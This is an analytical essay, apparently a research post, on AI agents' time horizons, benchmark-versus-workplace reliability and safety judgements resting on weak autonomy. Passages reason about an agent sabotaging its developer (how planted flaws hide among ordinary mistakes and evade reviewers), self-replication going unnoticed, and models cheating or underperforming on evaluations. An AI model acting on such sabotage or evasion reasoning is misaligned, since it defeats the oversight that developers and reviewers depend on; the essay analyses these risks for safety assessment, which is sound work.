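Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying whether AI systems speed up the research that improves them. On 5 November 2026 they reported that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), gives their range as roughly 1.3 to three times. The researchers think AI assistance probably caused most of the acceleration and saw no bottleneck that would stop it. Thezvi considers this several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline. *AI 2027* therefore seems to have overestimated task horizons and underestimated how much AI would help with research.

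Outsiders can't check the conclusion well. Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published report because, according to its co-founder Sam McCandlish, it was proprietary and could have helped competitors. Mother Jones quotes McCandlish as agreeing that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research but saying "it's hard to say exactly how much". Naam describes work by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration, so AI's contribution remains uncertain. The 3.6-month doubling time may already include some of the speed-up. If horizons nevertheless began to double twice as fast, they would reach one month in less than four months instead of seven.

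There is also a mathematical argument for acceleration. People can work on projects of any length, so a system that matched them at everything would have an unlimited horizon. A horizon that doubles at a constant rate never becomes unlimited, so the doubling time would have to shorten at some point for AI to reach that level. METR tested a curve with shrinking doubling times on models released up to March 2025. Steady exponential growth fitted much better, but the data could not rule out a later change.

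A gradual acceleration would matter mostly for the longest tasks. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, starting from 3.6 months, the lead time to a one-month horizon would barely change. The lead time to a one-year horizon would fall from 20 months to 16, or to 13 if each doubling took 20% less time. A developer relying on weak autonomy to prevent year-long sabotage would have up to seven fewer months to build safeguards, and the acceleration would be hard to detect from the early doublings.

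## Why agents do worse on real work than on benchmarks

METR's 40-hour horizon for GPT-6 Astra comes from software tasks that a computer can score. Two AI companies have published how often agents finish jobs their own staff give them, and the agents do much worse on those. If a harmful plan is more like a company's daily work than like METR's tasks, the safety margin is wider than the benchmark horizon suggests and will last longer.

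### OpenAI's record of its own research tasks

In November 2026, OpenAI published coding agents' success rates on tasks of different lengths that its own researchers had given them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) explains that the lengths are estimates of human effort and that the success rates count tasks agents completed without human intervention. Between March and October, the rate doubled to 46% on two- to four-hour tasks and rose from 13% to 35% on four- to eight-hour tasks.

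OpenAI's first report of this kind, in September, seems to have used a looser standard. According to the newsletter The Rundown AI, more than half of the report's successful four-to-eight-hour tasks required human intervention, and the charts left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. If 30 of 100 tasks have an uncertain outcome and the agent succeeds on 35 of the other 70, the chart shows 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 35% to 65%. OpenAI updated its method for the November report, so comparing figures within that report is safer than comparing them across the two.

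The rates also differ greatly by kind of work. Three rates in the table come from OpenAI's summary. The other two, for technical questions and building environments, come from a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Kind of task | Agents complete it alone |
|---|---|
| Monitoring a training run | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
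| Launching a training run | 35% |
| Building environments to train and evaluate models | 29% |
| Writing code that serves finished models to users | 25% |

Some of this spread may come from length, because checking on a training run probably takes a person less time than writing serving code.

Changes in the mix of tasks can also affect the trend. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement may come from changes in what researchers choose to delegate. Suppose a team gives its agents only monitoring and serving code, with one monitoring task for every four serving tasks. At the rates in the table, the agents succeed 36% of the time. If the team switches to three monitoring tasks for every two serving tasks, success rises to 57% although the agents are no better.

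Delegation can also hide progress if people ask for harder things as agents improve. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) examines the use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The share of individual users who asked for at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. Researchers may likewise be delegating harder tasks within each of OpenAI's time bands than they did in March. The published rates don't show which effect is larger, and they leave out most of the work that researchers keep for themselves. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that agents were still rarely used for high-level planning.

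### Naam's comparison with the benchmark

Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* compares the companies' figures with the horizons expected from benchmarks. He calculated that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. The Google figure comes from a similar chart that the company published with Gemini 4 Argon, its newest leading model, and that chart covers a single period.

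To predict horizons from benchmarks, he used the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a general score of AI ability, and a rule of thumb that METR's 80% horizon doubles with every five additional ECI points. He predicted a horizon of roughly nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times its figure, and roughly six hours for Google, 41 times its figure. He also found that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict.

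OpenAI's four success rates allow a rough check. The midpoints of the time bands, again taken as geometric means, are about 2.8 hours for the two-to-four-hour band and 5.7 hours for the four-to-eight-hour band. METR's formula has two adjustable numbers, so it fits two rates exactly, and the fitted curve gives the horizon at any success rate. The benchmark column assumes a 50% horizon of 40 hours and the usual β of 0.86.

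| Success rate | OpenAI's tasks, March | OpenAI's tasks, October | Benchmark | Benchmark divided by October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 13 min | 16 min | 8 h | 29 |
| 50% | 51 min | 2.2 h | 40 h | 18 |
| 5% | 16 h | 190 h | 1,230 h | 6 |

The top row supports both of Naam's claims, since the gap between benchmark and real work is about thirtyfold and the 80% horizon hardly moved in seven months. But the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in the same period, doubling about every five months, which is not much slower than the benchmark's 3.6 months. The 5% horizon grew twelvefold. An employer needs an 80% success rate, but an attacker may need only 5%, where the gap is smallest. The 5% horizon is also the least certain, because it extrapolates from tasks of at most eight hours to tasks of more than a month.

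Some requests fail because they are ambiguous or impossible, or because tools are broken. If a fifth of all requests fail for these reasons, no agent can succeed more than 80% of the time, so the 80% horizon stays at zero however good the agent becomes. METR has the same problem with faulty tasks and its 99% horizon. The effect can be large, although Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for it and concluded that it changes little. If a fifth of requests were hopeless in both months and METR's formula is fitted to the rest, the 80% horizon is 19 minutes in March and 44 minutes in October. That is a doubling about every six months, and the gap to the benchmark falls from 29-fold to 11-fold. The fifth is only an illustration, but Naam's claim of slow growth depends on the share of hopeless requests much more than his claim of a large gap does.

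Contractors timed by Kwa and colleagues took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on the same coding jobs, so a task's length depends on who is timed. Naam accepts a difference of up to tenfold but argues that his gaps are larger. If OpenAI's estimates are of the time its own researchers would need, this difference could explain the whole 18-fold gap at 50% success. At 80% success, it would leave a factor of two to seven of a 33-fold gap unexplained.

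Naam's "benchmark horizons" are extrapolations, because METR had not published an 80% horizon for the models in question. ErnestScribbler allows for a 2.3-fold error in METR's horizons, but an error of that size would not remove a 33-fold gap, which would still be between 14-fold and 76-fold.

Hanania, a writer who regards AI as a normal technology, soon used Naam's chart to answer a critic called Mouthy Infidel, who had argued that METR's horizons, the ECI and RE-Bench all show rapid exponential growth, and that extending these trends implies very short timelines to transformative AI. OpenAI's data are compatible with the growth on benchmarks, but they cast doubt on using it to predict what agents can do at work.

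Naam himself raises the best objection to taking comfort from the gap, which is that exponential growth would close it quickly. Even a hundredfold gap would take only about seven doublings to close, and the 33-fold gap would take five, or 18 months at the benchmark's pace. His case for a lasting margin therefore depends on the slow growth of the 80% horizon, which is the less secure of his two findings.

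Agents that often fail can still be very useful to people who check their work, so a short horizon at OpenAI is compatible with METR's finding that AI has sped up research at Anthropic. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers preferred the company's latest internal model to a mid-career human engineer with access to a 2024 model. The sample is small and comes from the company that makes the model, but the result fits how these researchers use agents. They can start several at once and keep only what works, and so can a criminal who understands the job.

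### Designing tests and judging arguments

OpenAI's tasks include a lot of ordinary programming. For its November update, METR also set two tasks that depend almost entirely on judgement. One was to design new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful. The other was to score philosophical arguments, which the models did worse than people.

The results on the design task are less clear than that verdict suggests. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises the *MIT Technology Review* article, reports that some newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, reach what METR calls "borderline above the bar", whereas models were "clearly below the bar" a year ago. Faisal writes that no model cleared the bar on judgement-heavy work. Both could be right if a design can meet a minimum standard and still not be one that METR would want to run. The change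 over the year matters more for the safety margin than the exact grade. If models went from clearly inadequate to borderline in twelve months, their weakness at judgement is shrinking too, though nobody has measured how fast.

Matt Putz, one of the METR researchers behind the update, expects it to remain difficult to establish trends on tasks that are hard to verify. METR can count passes and failures on a coding task, but on a design task it has to rely on the opinions of a few specialists, which may change as they see more designs. Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and said he wasn't surprised by the result.

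OpenAI's researchers describe a similar weakness. They think people are still better than models at choosing promising directions and at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing. Staff who worked on the early training of GPT-6 Astra credited people with all its main ideas. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, researchers in the same area said they developed ideas in conversation with Codex. One said his main idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change, and another said he had no confidence that people would keep their advantage for long.

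### Training on what a computer can check

A likely cause is how developers train the models. Reinforcement learning needs quick, reliable feedback on a huge number of attempts. A test suite can show within seconds whether a program works, but it may take a year to find out whether a research direction was a good choice, and the result can depend on luck. Newsroom America reports that reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

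Epoch AI, which produces the ECI, found the same pattern when it studied whether AI progress has sped up. It found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to verify.

Like training, benchmarks favour tasks that can be scored automatically. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that this makes METR's tasks so unrealistic that the horizons are almost no evidence about the large-scale effects of AI. He cites differences that METR itself listed between its tasks and real ones. METR's tasks require fewer value judgements because they are scored automatically, and none involves working with or against other agents. Few limit the agent's resources, and very few punish a single mistake. Lee adds that in real workplaces, goals may change during the work and people may disagree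 afterwards about whether it was done well.

Witkin's conclusion is too strong for safety assessments, because some harmful tasks have the features he calls unrealistic. A program written to take over a computer either works or doesn't, and an attacker who tests it on a private copy of the target faces no penalty for failures.

Checkability also explains only part of OpenAI's results. If it were the main cause, agents should do well on code, which engineers can test, and badly on writing. Yet TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates from August to October of 69% for communication tasks, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. Serving code has the lowest rate in the earlier table, although engineers can run and time it. Researchers may accept a passable message more readily than a passable program,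 or the serving code may depend on knowledge about the company's systems that agents lack.

### Missing context and late feedback

METR's task descriptions contain what a skilled stranger needs to do the task. Requests at work often leave out much of what matters. An engineer asked to speed up a service may know from a complaint last year that another team depends on a quirk in its output. An agent that doesn't know this may remove the quirk while doing what it was told, and somebody will have to undo the change.

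A new benchmark, ShellBench, tests agents on everyday personal tasks involving emails, calendars, spreadsheets, receipts and chats, some of them out of date and some of them phishing attempts. Researchers from Hugging Face, Red Hat and the University of California, Berkeley, among others, created it by drawing on more than 10 million anonymised interactions between people and agents. According to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*, which relays a TechCrunch report, leading agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta failed on more than a third of attempts. GPT-6 Astra did best, but it succeeded in all three identical runs on fewer than half of the tasks.

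The specific failures seem to come from not using context. In one task, agents overlooked the need to collect a child from school in 79.5% of cases. In another, they recommended duplicate or incorrect bill payments 40.3% of the time. Neither task requires rare skill or many steps. Agents that can finish a week-long software project often fail to plan a day around a school run, which takes most people much less than a week. How long a task takes a person is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is for an agent, outside the kind of task METR uses.

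About 10% of ShellBench attempts that produced a correct result also broke at least one safety requirement. Scoring only the result would count them as successes. This is one reason benchmark scores overstate how much employers can rely on agents. It also makes unreliable agents dangerous as assistants, even when they are too weak to be useful to an attacker.

The scaffold made a large difference on ShellBench. Meta's Muse Wonder Full succeeded 56% of the time in one scaffold and 38.1% in another. GPT-6 Astra beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in the first and lost to it in the second. The choice of model generally mattered more than the scaffold, but the scaffold had a larger effect on stronger models than on weaker ones. Some of the gap between benchmarks and real work may therefore close even without better models, as developers build software that gives the agent the right calendar entry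 or document.

Mistakes are harder to fix when feedback comes late. Prompt feedback from tests may explain why software agents recovered from most of their first mistakes, but in much office work feedback comes long after the mistake. TechRadar reports that OpenAI's agents often need close supervision because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take substantial effort to correct. An agent can't learn from a colleague's objection that arrives after its run has ended, and the next agent on the task will know about it only if somebody writes it down.

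### Harms that resemble a benchmark

Whether the wider margin on real work offers protection depends on the harm. Breaking into computers is close to the benchmark because the goal is clear, the agent learns quickly whether a step has worked, and METR's suite has included cybersecurity tasks from the start. An intruder, like METR's human testers, is also unfamiliar with the system, so there is no reason to discount the horizon for the 5-to-18-fold advantage that insiders have. For this harm, an assessor should use a horizon of about 40 hours rather than the two hours from OpenAI's own tasks. The benchmark still overstates an agent's ability to attack a monitored target, because METR's tasks rarely penalize mistakes.

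Self-replication gives an agent mixed feedback. The agent can check immediately whether a copy runs, but it may not learn that somebody has noticed the copy until they shut the machine down. Fraud also gives mixed feedback. An agent has to judge what will persuade a stranger, but it can try thousands of people and see whether each one pays.

A research programme to develop a weapon is more like METR's judgement tasks. Weak long-horizon autonomy protects most against an AI system or a novice working without expert help, because an expert could make the choices and give agents the parts that they can check. OpenAI's researchers already divide their work this way.

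The lead time is longer for messy harms of this kind. On OpenAI's tasks, agents have a 50% horizon of 2.2 hours, which is 6.2 doublings short of a working month. If the horizon kept doubling every five months, as it did from March to October, agents would reach a working month in about 31 months, around May 2029. If it doubled every 3.6 months, as on the benchmark, they would get there in 22 months, in August 2028. On METR's own tasks, they would reach the same threshold in 2027. All three dates assume steady growth, and the 2029 date rests on two months of data from a single company.

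OpenAI's record is the most direct evidence about sabotage inside an AI company, because a saboteur would be doing this same work. The lack of context that hurts agents on ordinary jobs would also make a long deception harder to keep up. But a saboteur doesn't have to finish the task well. When agents need help with three out of four jobs on serving code, a flaw that an agent planted on purpose looks much like the ordinary mistakes around it. If reviewers catch 90% of flaws, an agent that plants ten has a 65% chance of getting at least one through, and the nine or so they catch may not raise suspicion.

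## Whether the last errors disappear or persist

Agents at OpenAI fall much further behind the benchmark at an 80% success rate than at 5%. An agent that works without supervision or has to keep up a deception for months needs to succeed closer to 99% of the time. If the last few errors are the slowest to disappear, weak autonomy could remain a barrier to some harms long after agents can complete tasks of the required length half the time.

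### Two pictures of the last errors

In the smooth picture, a better model makes errors rarer on easy and hard tasks alike, so the length of tasks it can complete grows by the same factor at 50%, 80% and 99% success. In the long-tail picture, the agent keeps failing on some unusual cases even after its average performance has become excellent. For example, an AI travel agent might book thousands of trips correctly and still make a mistake whenever two passengers share a name.

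The Weibull curve can represent both pictures if we add one number to it:

S(t) = (1 − r) · 2^(−(t/h)^k)

Here r is the share of tasks, at every length, that contain a case the agent can't handle. In the smooth picture r is zero. If r is 2%, the agent never reaches 99% success at any task length, however large h becomes. But with a constant hazard, its 50% horizon is only 3% shorter than it would be if r were zero, and its 80% horizon is 9% shorter. An evaluator who looked only at those two horizons would hardly notice the difference.

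METR expects the true 99% horizon to follow a similar trend to the 50% and 80% horizons, because those two trends resemble each other. This inference is weak because, as the example shows, the 50% and 80% trends would look alike whether or not a residue of errors persisted.

Evaluators could tell the pictures apart by tracking the failure rate on short tasks from one model to the next. In the smooth picture, each doubling of the horizon halves that rate if the hazard is constant, and cuts it by about a third if k is 0.6. In the long-tail picture, the rate falls to r and then stops. An agent that fails one short task in 1,000 has a 74% chance of completing 300 without a failure, while an agent with a 2% residue has a 0.2% chance. The tasks would have to vary widely, because repeating a few familiar ones can't expose a case that none of them contains. They would also have to be free of faults,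 because a failure caused by a broken task looks the same as one caused by a case the agent can't handle.

### How far off 99% is

Without such data, an assessor can only extend the fitted curves. Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours in April 2026. Under a constant hazard, its 99% horizon is the t for which 2^(−t/16) = 0.99:

t = 16 · log₂(1/0.99) = 16 × 0.0145 = 0.23 hours, or 14 minutes

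Under the Weibull curve, we raise 0.0145 to the power 1/k before multiplying by 16 hours. With k = 0.6, this gives a 99% horizon of 50 seconds. The next table shows how long the 99% horizon would take to reach an eight-hour working day if it doubled every 3.6 months.

| Curve | 99% horizon | Doublings needed to reach 8 hours | Months needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 14 min | 5.1 | 18 |
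| METR's curve (β = 0.86) | 4.6 min | 6.7 | 24 |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 50 sec | 9.2 | 33 |

Counting from April 2026, agents would reach 99% reliability on a day's work in October 2027 under a constant hazard, when their 50% horizon would be about three working months. Under the Weibull curve, they would reach it in January 2029, when their 50% horizon would be more than four and a half working years. Agents would therefore have an even chance of finishing very long projects well before anyone could leave them alone with a day's work.

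These dates assume that the curve keeps its shape and that there is no residue. If k rose from 0.6 to 1 while the 50% horizon stayed at 16 hours, the 99% horizon would become 17 times as long, equivalent to about 15 months of progress. If the residue were above 1%, systems would never reach 99% reliability.

The curves may also be wrong this far from the data. Hamilton estimated a shape of 0.37 for METR's human testers, who succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. These figures imply that a skilled professional is 99% reliable only on tasks that take less than a tenth of a second. People do far better than that, so the curve fitted to their results on long tasks must be wrong for very short ones, and the same may be true of the curves for agents.

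### The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons

In the smooth picture, the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons should stay constant as models improve. That ratio is 3.1 under a constant hazard and 6.6 under a Weibull curve with k = 0.6. The last column of the table uses METR's formula to extrapolate from each model's two horizons to its 99% horizon.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | Implied 99% horizon |
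|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 56 min | 15 min | 3.7 | 43 sec |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 138 min | 25 min | 5.5 | 29 sec |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 289 min | 27 min | 10.7 | 7 sec |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12 h | 70 min | 10.3 | 19 sec |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | at least 16 h | 4 h | at least 4 | at most 10 min |

The ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon nearly tripled during 2025. Opus 4.5 doubled GPT-5's 50% horizon but had almost the same 80% horizon, which METR attributed to its comparatively strong performance on longer tasks. An observer at the end of 2025 could have concluded that agents were sometimes completing longer tasks without becoming more reliable. Mythos Preview then more than tripled the 80% horizon in two months. Its ratio is uncertain because METR gives only a lower bound for its 50% horizon. If that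 horizon is 32 hours, the ratio is 8 and the implied 99% horizon is about two minutes.

Some of the widening may come from how METR fits its curves. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) tests other curves, and if the largest shifts they produced applied to Opus 4.6, its ratio would fall from 10.3 to 3.3. The note's author thinks the choice of tasks creates even more uncertainty than the choice of curve. So the benchmark data are consistent with the last errors either disappearing or persisting.

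The ratio also rose on real work, from about four in March 2026 to about eight in October, according to the curve fitted to OpenAI's research tasks. Researchers may have given agents some hopeless requests, which would cause failures that no model could avoid. If a fifth of requests were hopeless in both months, the ratio on the rest still rose, but by less, from 3.7 to 5.7.

### Measuring reliability apart from accuracy

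Rabanser and colleagues tested reliability directly, using twelve measures in four groups that they drew from fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

| Dimension | Question | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent do the same thing when someone runs it again? | Five runs of each task, with random word choice switched off where the developer allows it |
| Robustness | Does it cope when conditions change? | Reworded requests, renamed or reformatted data, and tools that fail with a probability of 20% |
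| Predictability | Does it know when it is likely to be wrong? | The agent rates its confidence after finishing |
| Safety | How bad are its failures? | A language model searches the record of each run for broken rules |

They used GAIA, a benchmark of 165 assistant tasks that require browsing the web and handling files, and τ-bench, which simulates an airline's customer service. Over 24 months of model releases, overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, even for the latest models. The version of the paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning covers models up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and corrects a mistake readers found in how the earlier preprint calculated consistency.

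Progress is uneven across the measures behind the average. Newer models are noticeably better at matching their confidence to their success rate, and they break far fewer rules. Most models already handle failing tools well. But many still give different results when someone rewords a request, for example by asking to "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". Consistency has improved little, and small models are often at least as consistent as large ones.

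An agent can become less consistent by getting better, so low consistency doesn't prove that there is a long tail. Suppose one agent always succeeds on half of its tasks and always fails on the other half. Its consistency is 1. A better agent also always succeeds on the first half, but succeeds 80% of the time on each task in the second. Its accuracy is 90% and its consistency is 0.68. A flat consistency score may therefore mean that models now sometimes complete tasks they used to fail every time.

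Findings on confidence give more support to the long-tail picture. Rabanser and colleagues measured how well an agent's confidence separates its successes from its failures. This separation improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. An agent that could identify its doubtful answers could pass them to a person, and the remaining errors would do little damage. If the agent is as confident in its rare failures as in its successes, nobody can tell from its confidence which results to check.

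Faulty tests explain some of the apparent errors. Other researchers had found mistakes in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. With the faulty tasks removed, accuracy rose significantly, and predictability and safety improved for nearly every agent, but consistency did not reliably improve. The paper covers only two benchmarks, with one scaffold each, so results might differ for other kinds of work.

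Some newer benchmarks measure how often a model succeeds on every one of several attempts at the same task. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports, citing OpenAI, that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of questions correctly on all five attempts in a test that uses real spreadsheets and reports. Its accuracy on a single attempt must then lie between 62.5%, if it always fails the other questions, and 91%, if it has the same chance of success on every question. The article gives no comparable result for an older model, so the figure doesn't show a trend.

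The essay *AI's Reliability Gap* collects more of these scores. On a banking version of τ-bench, GPT-5.5 completed about 37% of tasks on a single try and 21% on all four tries. If every task had been equally hard for it, it would have completed only 2% on all four. Its failures are therefore concentrated in tasks that it rarely or never completes, as they were in METR's data.

Human-in-Loop-Bench, another of the essay's examples, removes information that an agent needs, or makes the instructions ambiguous or contradictory, and checks whether the agent asks the user about it. In the original results, models completed 75 to 89% of the tasks within three tries when they had all the information, and 4 to 24% when they didn't. Ambiguous requests are common in offices, so they may come up often at work even if they are rare in a benchmark.

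The essay argues that AI will probably remain unreliable well into the future, though its author concedes that nobody can show this with confidence. Developers have had to increase computing power exponentially to get steady gains in accuracy, and they may not be able to keep doing so. Nobody has yet measured how reliability responds to computing power. Reliability might respond less than accuracy does, but Rabanser and colleagues found that rule-breaking fell, so developers can improve at least some parts of reliability.

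### The precedent of self-driving cars

Driverless cars are a well-known case of a technology whose last errors took far longer to deal with than its first. In 2005, five driverless vehicles finished a 132-mile desert course in a race organised by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving project, opened rides with nobody at the wheel to the general public 15 years later, in 2020, and only in part of the Phoenix area.

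Waymo reached that point without having to remove every rare error, by limiting its cars to certain places and keeping people on call to help them remotely. *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World* (Carchidi, 2026) describes a case where that help ran short. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put traffic signals out of action, and a number of Waymo cars stopped in the streets with hazard lights flashing. The remote operators seem to have been overwhelmed, and the company halted its service for the day.

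The power cut also shows that rare errors can happen all at once. Suppose each of 1,000 cars needs a person's help once in 1,000 hours. If the cars get into trouble independently, they make about one request an hour, which one operator can handle, but if a single event confuses all of them, 1,000 requests arrive together. Copies of one AI model working for many companies would share the same weak points, so a person who can rescue only one agent at a time would offer little protection if one event confused them all.

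Carchidi doubts that further progress with current methods will provide the guarantees that aircraft or nuclear plants need. He wants the US government to spend $1.5 billion over five years on safety-critical uses of neuro-symbolic AI, which combines machine learning with explicit rules and logic. If he is right, the last errors will persist until developers change their methods, and extrapolating from past improvement won't predict when that happens.

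The precedent applies best to work in which mistakes have serious consequences and practice is dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that these risks slowed the collection of driving data. A software agent can practise on a copy of a program millions of times without hurting anybody, so the last stage of its development might be much shorter.

### Which harms the last errors would prevent

Suppose an agent is sabotaging a company and has to behave plausibly on each of 120 working days. If it handles a situation badly enough to make a colleague suspicious on 2% of days, it has a 9% chance of lasting to the end. If better training cuts that to 0.1% of days, its chance is 89%. The plan's success therefore depends on the last errors, as does the success of a month-long operation that gets only one try and fails if it makes a mistake. A long tail of errors would protect against both for as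 long as it lasted, though in the sabotage case only if colleagues noticed the slips.

The same remaining errors barely matter to a criminal who attacks many companies. If 2% of targets contain something the agent can't handle, an attack that would succeed 30% of the time succeeds 29.4% of the time. A long tail of rare errors wouldn't noticeably delay crimes that still work when some attempts fail, such as fraud against thousands of people or break-ins at any of 1,000 similar networks. Premise 2, that models fail on long chains, could therefore remain true at 99% reliability without protecting the victims.

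Persistent rare errors also cause accidents, and the number of accidents can rise as agents improve because people check their work less. Suppose a company gives its agents 1,000 tasks a week. If the agents fail on 10% of tasks, staff check everything and catch 95% of the 100 failures, so five reach customers. If the failure rate falls to 1%, staff check only one task in five. They catch about two of the ten failures, and eight reach customers.

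Rabanser and colleagues recommend requiring more reliability from agents that are given more independence. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant whose work a person reviews, but unacceptable working on its own. People in many workplaces still review agents' work. *AI's Reliability Gap* cites a study by Pan and colleagues in which 68% of agents in real use took at most ten steps before a person stepped in. Serious failures are still too common to drop that review. According to the same essay, Rabanser and colleagues found breaches of medium or high severity on 6% of tasks for GPT-5.5 and 12% for Claude Opus 4.7.

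## Safety decisions that have relied on weak autonomy

Since 2025, AI companies and METR have published formal judgements that particular models were too weak at long tasks to cause a catastrophe. Most of them concern self-replication, or a system taking over AI research so that dangerous abilities appear faster than people can prepare for them. The judgements matter because companies have promised to act on them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve companies with a frontier safety policy, which sets out the abilities that would oblige a company to add safeguards.

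### The judgements of 2025

METR evaluated GPT-5 before its release in August 2025. Three months later, METR restated its conclusion that GPT-5 and further incremental development of similar models were unlikely to pose risks by automating AI research or by replicating on their own. GPT-5's 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. By METR's formula, with the β of 0.86 used earlier, GPT-5 would have about an 8% chance of completing a task that takes a person a working week and a 2% chance of completing one that takes a month.

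METR had to assume that its tests showed what GPT-5 could do. It used AI to review the model's written reasoning, and this review suggested that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose, though it also found many cases of cheating. METR also relied partly on OpenAI's word, because OpenAI's answers to an assurance checklist made METR more confident that its results weren't misleading.

The judgement also covered future models, on the assumption that they would resemble GPT-5. In November 2025, METR checked this assumption for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It estimated a 50% horizon of 162 minutes, with an interval from 75 to 350 minutes, and found no risky changes in the model's design, training incentives, tools or access. METR needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff to publish its account.

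The margin was wide but didn't last long. Even at the top of METR's interval, Codex-Max's time horizon was 4.8 doublings short of a month, a gap that would take 17 months to close at a doubling time of 3.6 months. Thirteen months after GPT-5 came out, GPT-6 Astra had a horizon of about 40 hours, and the best model's chance of finishing a week-long task had risen from about 8% to about 50%.

In a 2025 pilot report on sabotage, Anthropic argued that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was "very low but not negligible" and that the same held for future models within a stated scope. METR (2025) reviewed drafts of the report.

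The International AI Safety Report, which 30 countries back, was updated in October 2025, nine months after its first edition. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained why in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. Between January and August, the length of software tasks that the best systems completed half the time had risen from about 40 minutes to over two hours. The 2026 edition, published in February, concluded that current systems lacked the abilities needed for a loss of control, though they were getting better at working autonomously. The equivalent task length for Claude Mythos Preview, which appeared two months later, was at least 16 hours.

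### OpenAI's thresholds

The April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on severe risks, has tracked categories and research categories. OpenAI must add safeguards when a model crosses a threshold in a tracked category, while it studies research categories without setting thresholds. Long-range autonomy is a research category, defined as the ability to carry out a long sequence of actions that would cause severe harm, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI had therefore not promised to act when models reached any particular time horizon.

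OpenAI tracks AI self-improvement as a category with two thresholds. A model reaches the High threshold if it helps OpenAI's researchers, compared with how they worked in 2024, as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant would. It reaches the Critical threshold if it fully automates AI research, or if it produces a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. When 27 of 28 researchers preferred OpenAI's latest internal model to a mid-career engineer, they were making almost the same comparison as the one that defines the High threshold. A model can reach that threshold while a person checks everything it does, so weak autonomy is not a reason to think a model is below it.

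For some risks, OpenAI stopped relying on its models' inability altogether. In December 2025, it said it was assuming that new models could pose a "high" risk, and that it would reduce the risk with layers of safeguards, such as training models to respond safely to harmful requests. In May 2026, it published its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026) to meet new laws in California and the European Union. Under the framework, OpenAI assesses the models it releases for the risk that they get around oversight, but only sometimes assesses those it uses internally. An assessment tied to release comes late for the risk from automated research, because a model starts speeding up its developer's work before the public can use it.

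### Anthropic's threshold for AI research

In 2025, Anthropic's threshold for AI research was a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Researchers have projects that last weeks, so a model that can't keep a long project on course would fall short. Short research tests became less useful for showing that a model was below the threshold, because models passed nearly all of them. According to a discussion quoted by LessWrong user wunan, all of Anthropic's AI research tests were close to saturation by the time of the system card (the company's report on a model's abilities and safety) for Claude Opus 4.5.

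Anthropic also asked employees who used the model heavily how much faster it made them. The median answer was twice as fast, and the average was more than three times as fast. Wunan doubted the figures because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. In a METR experiment in 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer on their tasks with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Self-reports are therefore weak evidence about whether AI is speeding up research, and Anthropic used a staff survey as evidence that it isn't.

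In its first Risk Report (February 2026), Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic's staff survey had too few participants, its answer options were too coarse, and its framing could affect the answers. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based only on the evidence in the report.

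The size of the sample matters even when everyone gives the same answer. If all 16 people surveyed say that a model couldn't replace a junior colleague, as many as 17% of the whole staff might still think it could (the upper end of a 95% interval). A small survey could easily miss the few people who have found a better way to use the model, and they may be the ones who know what it can do.

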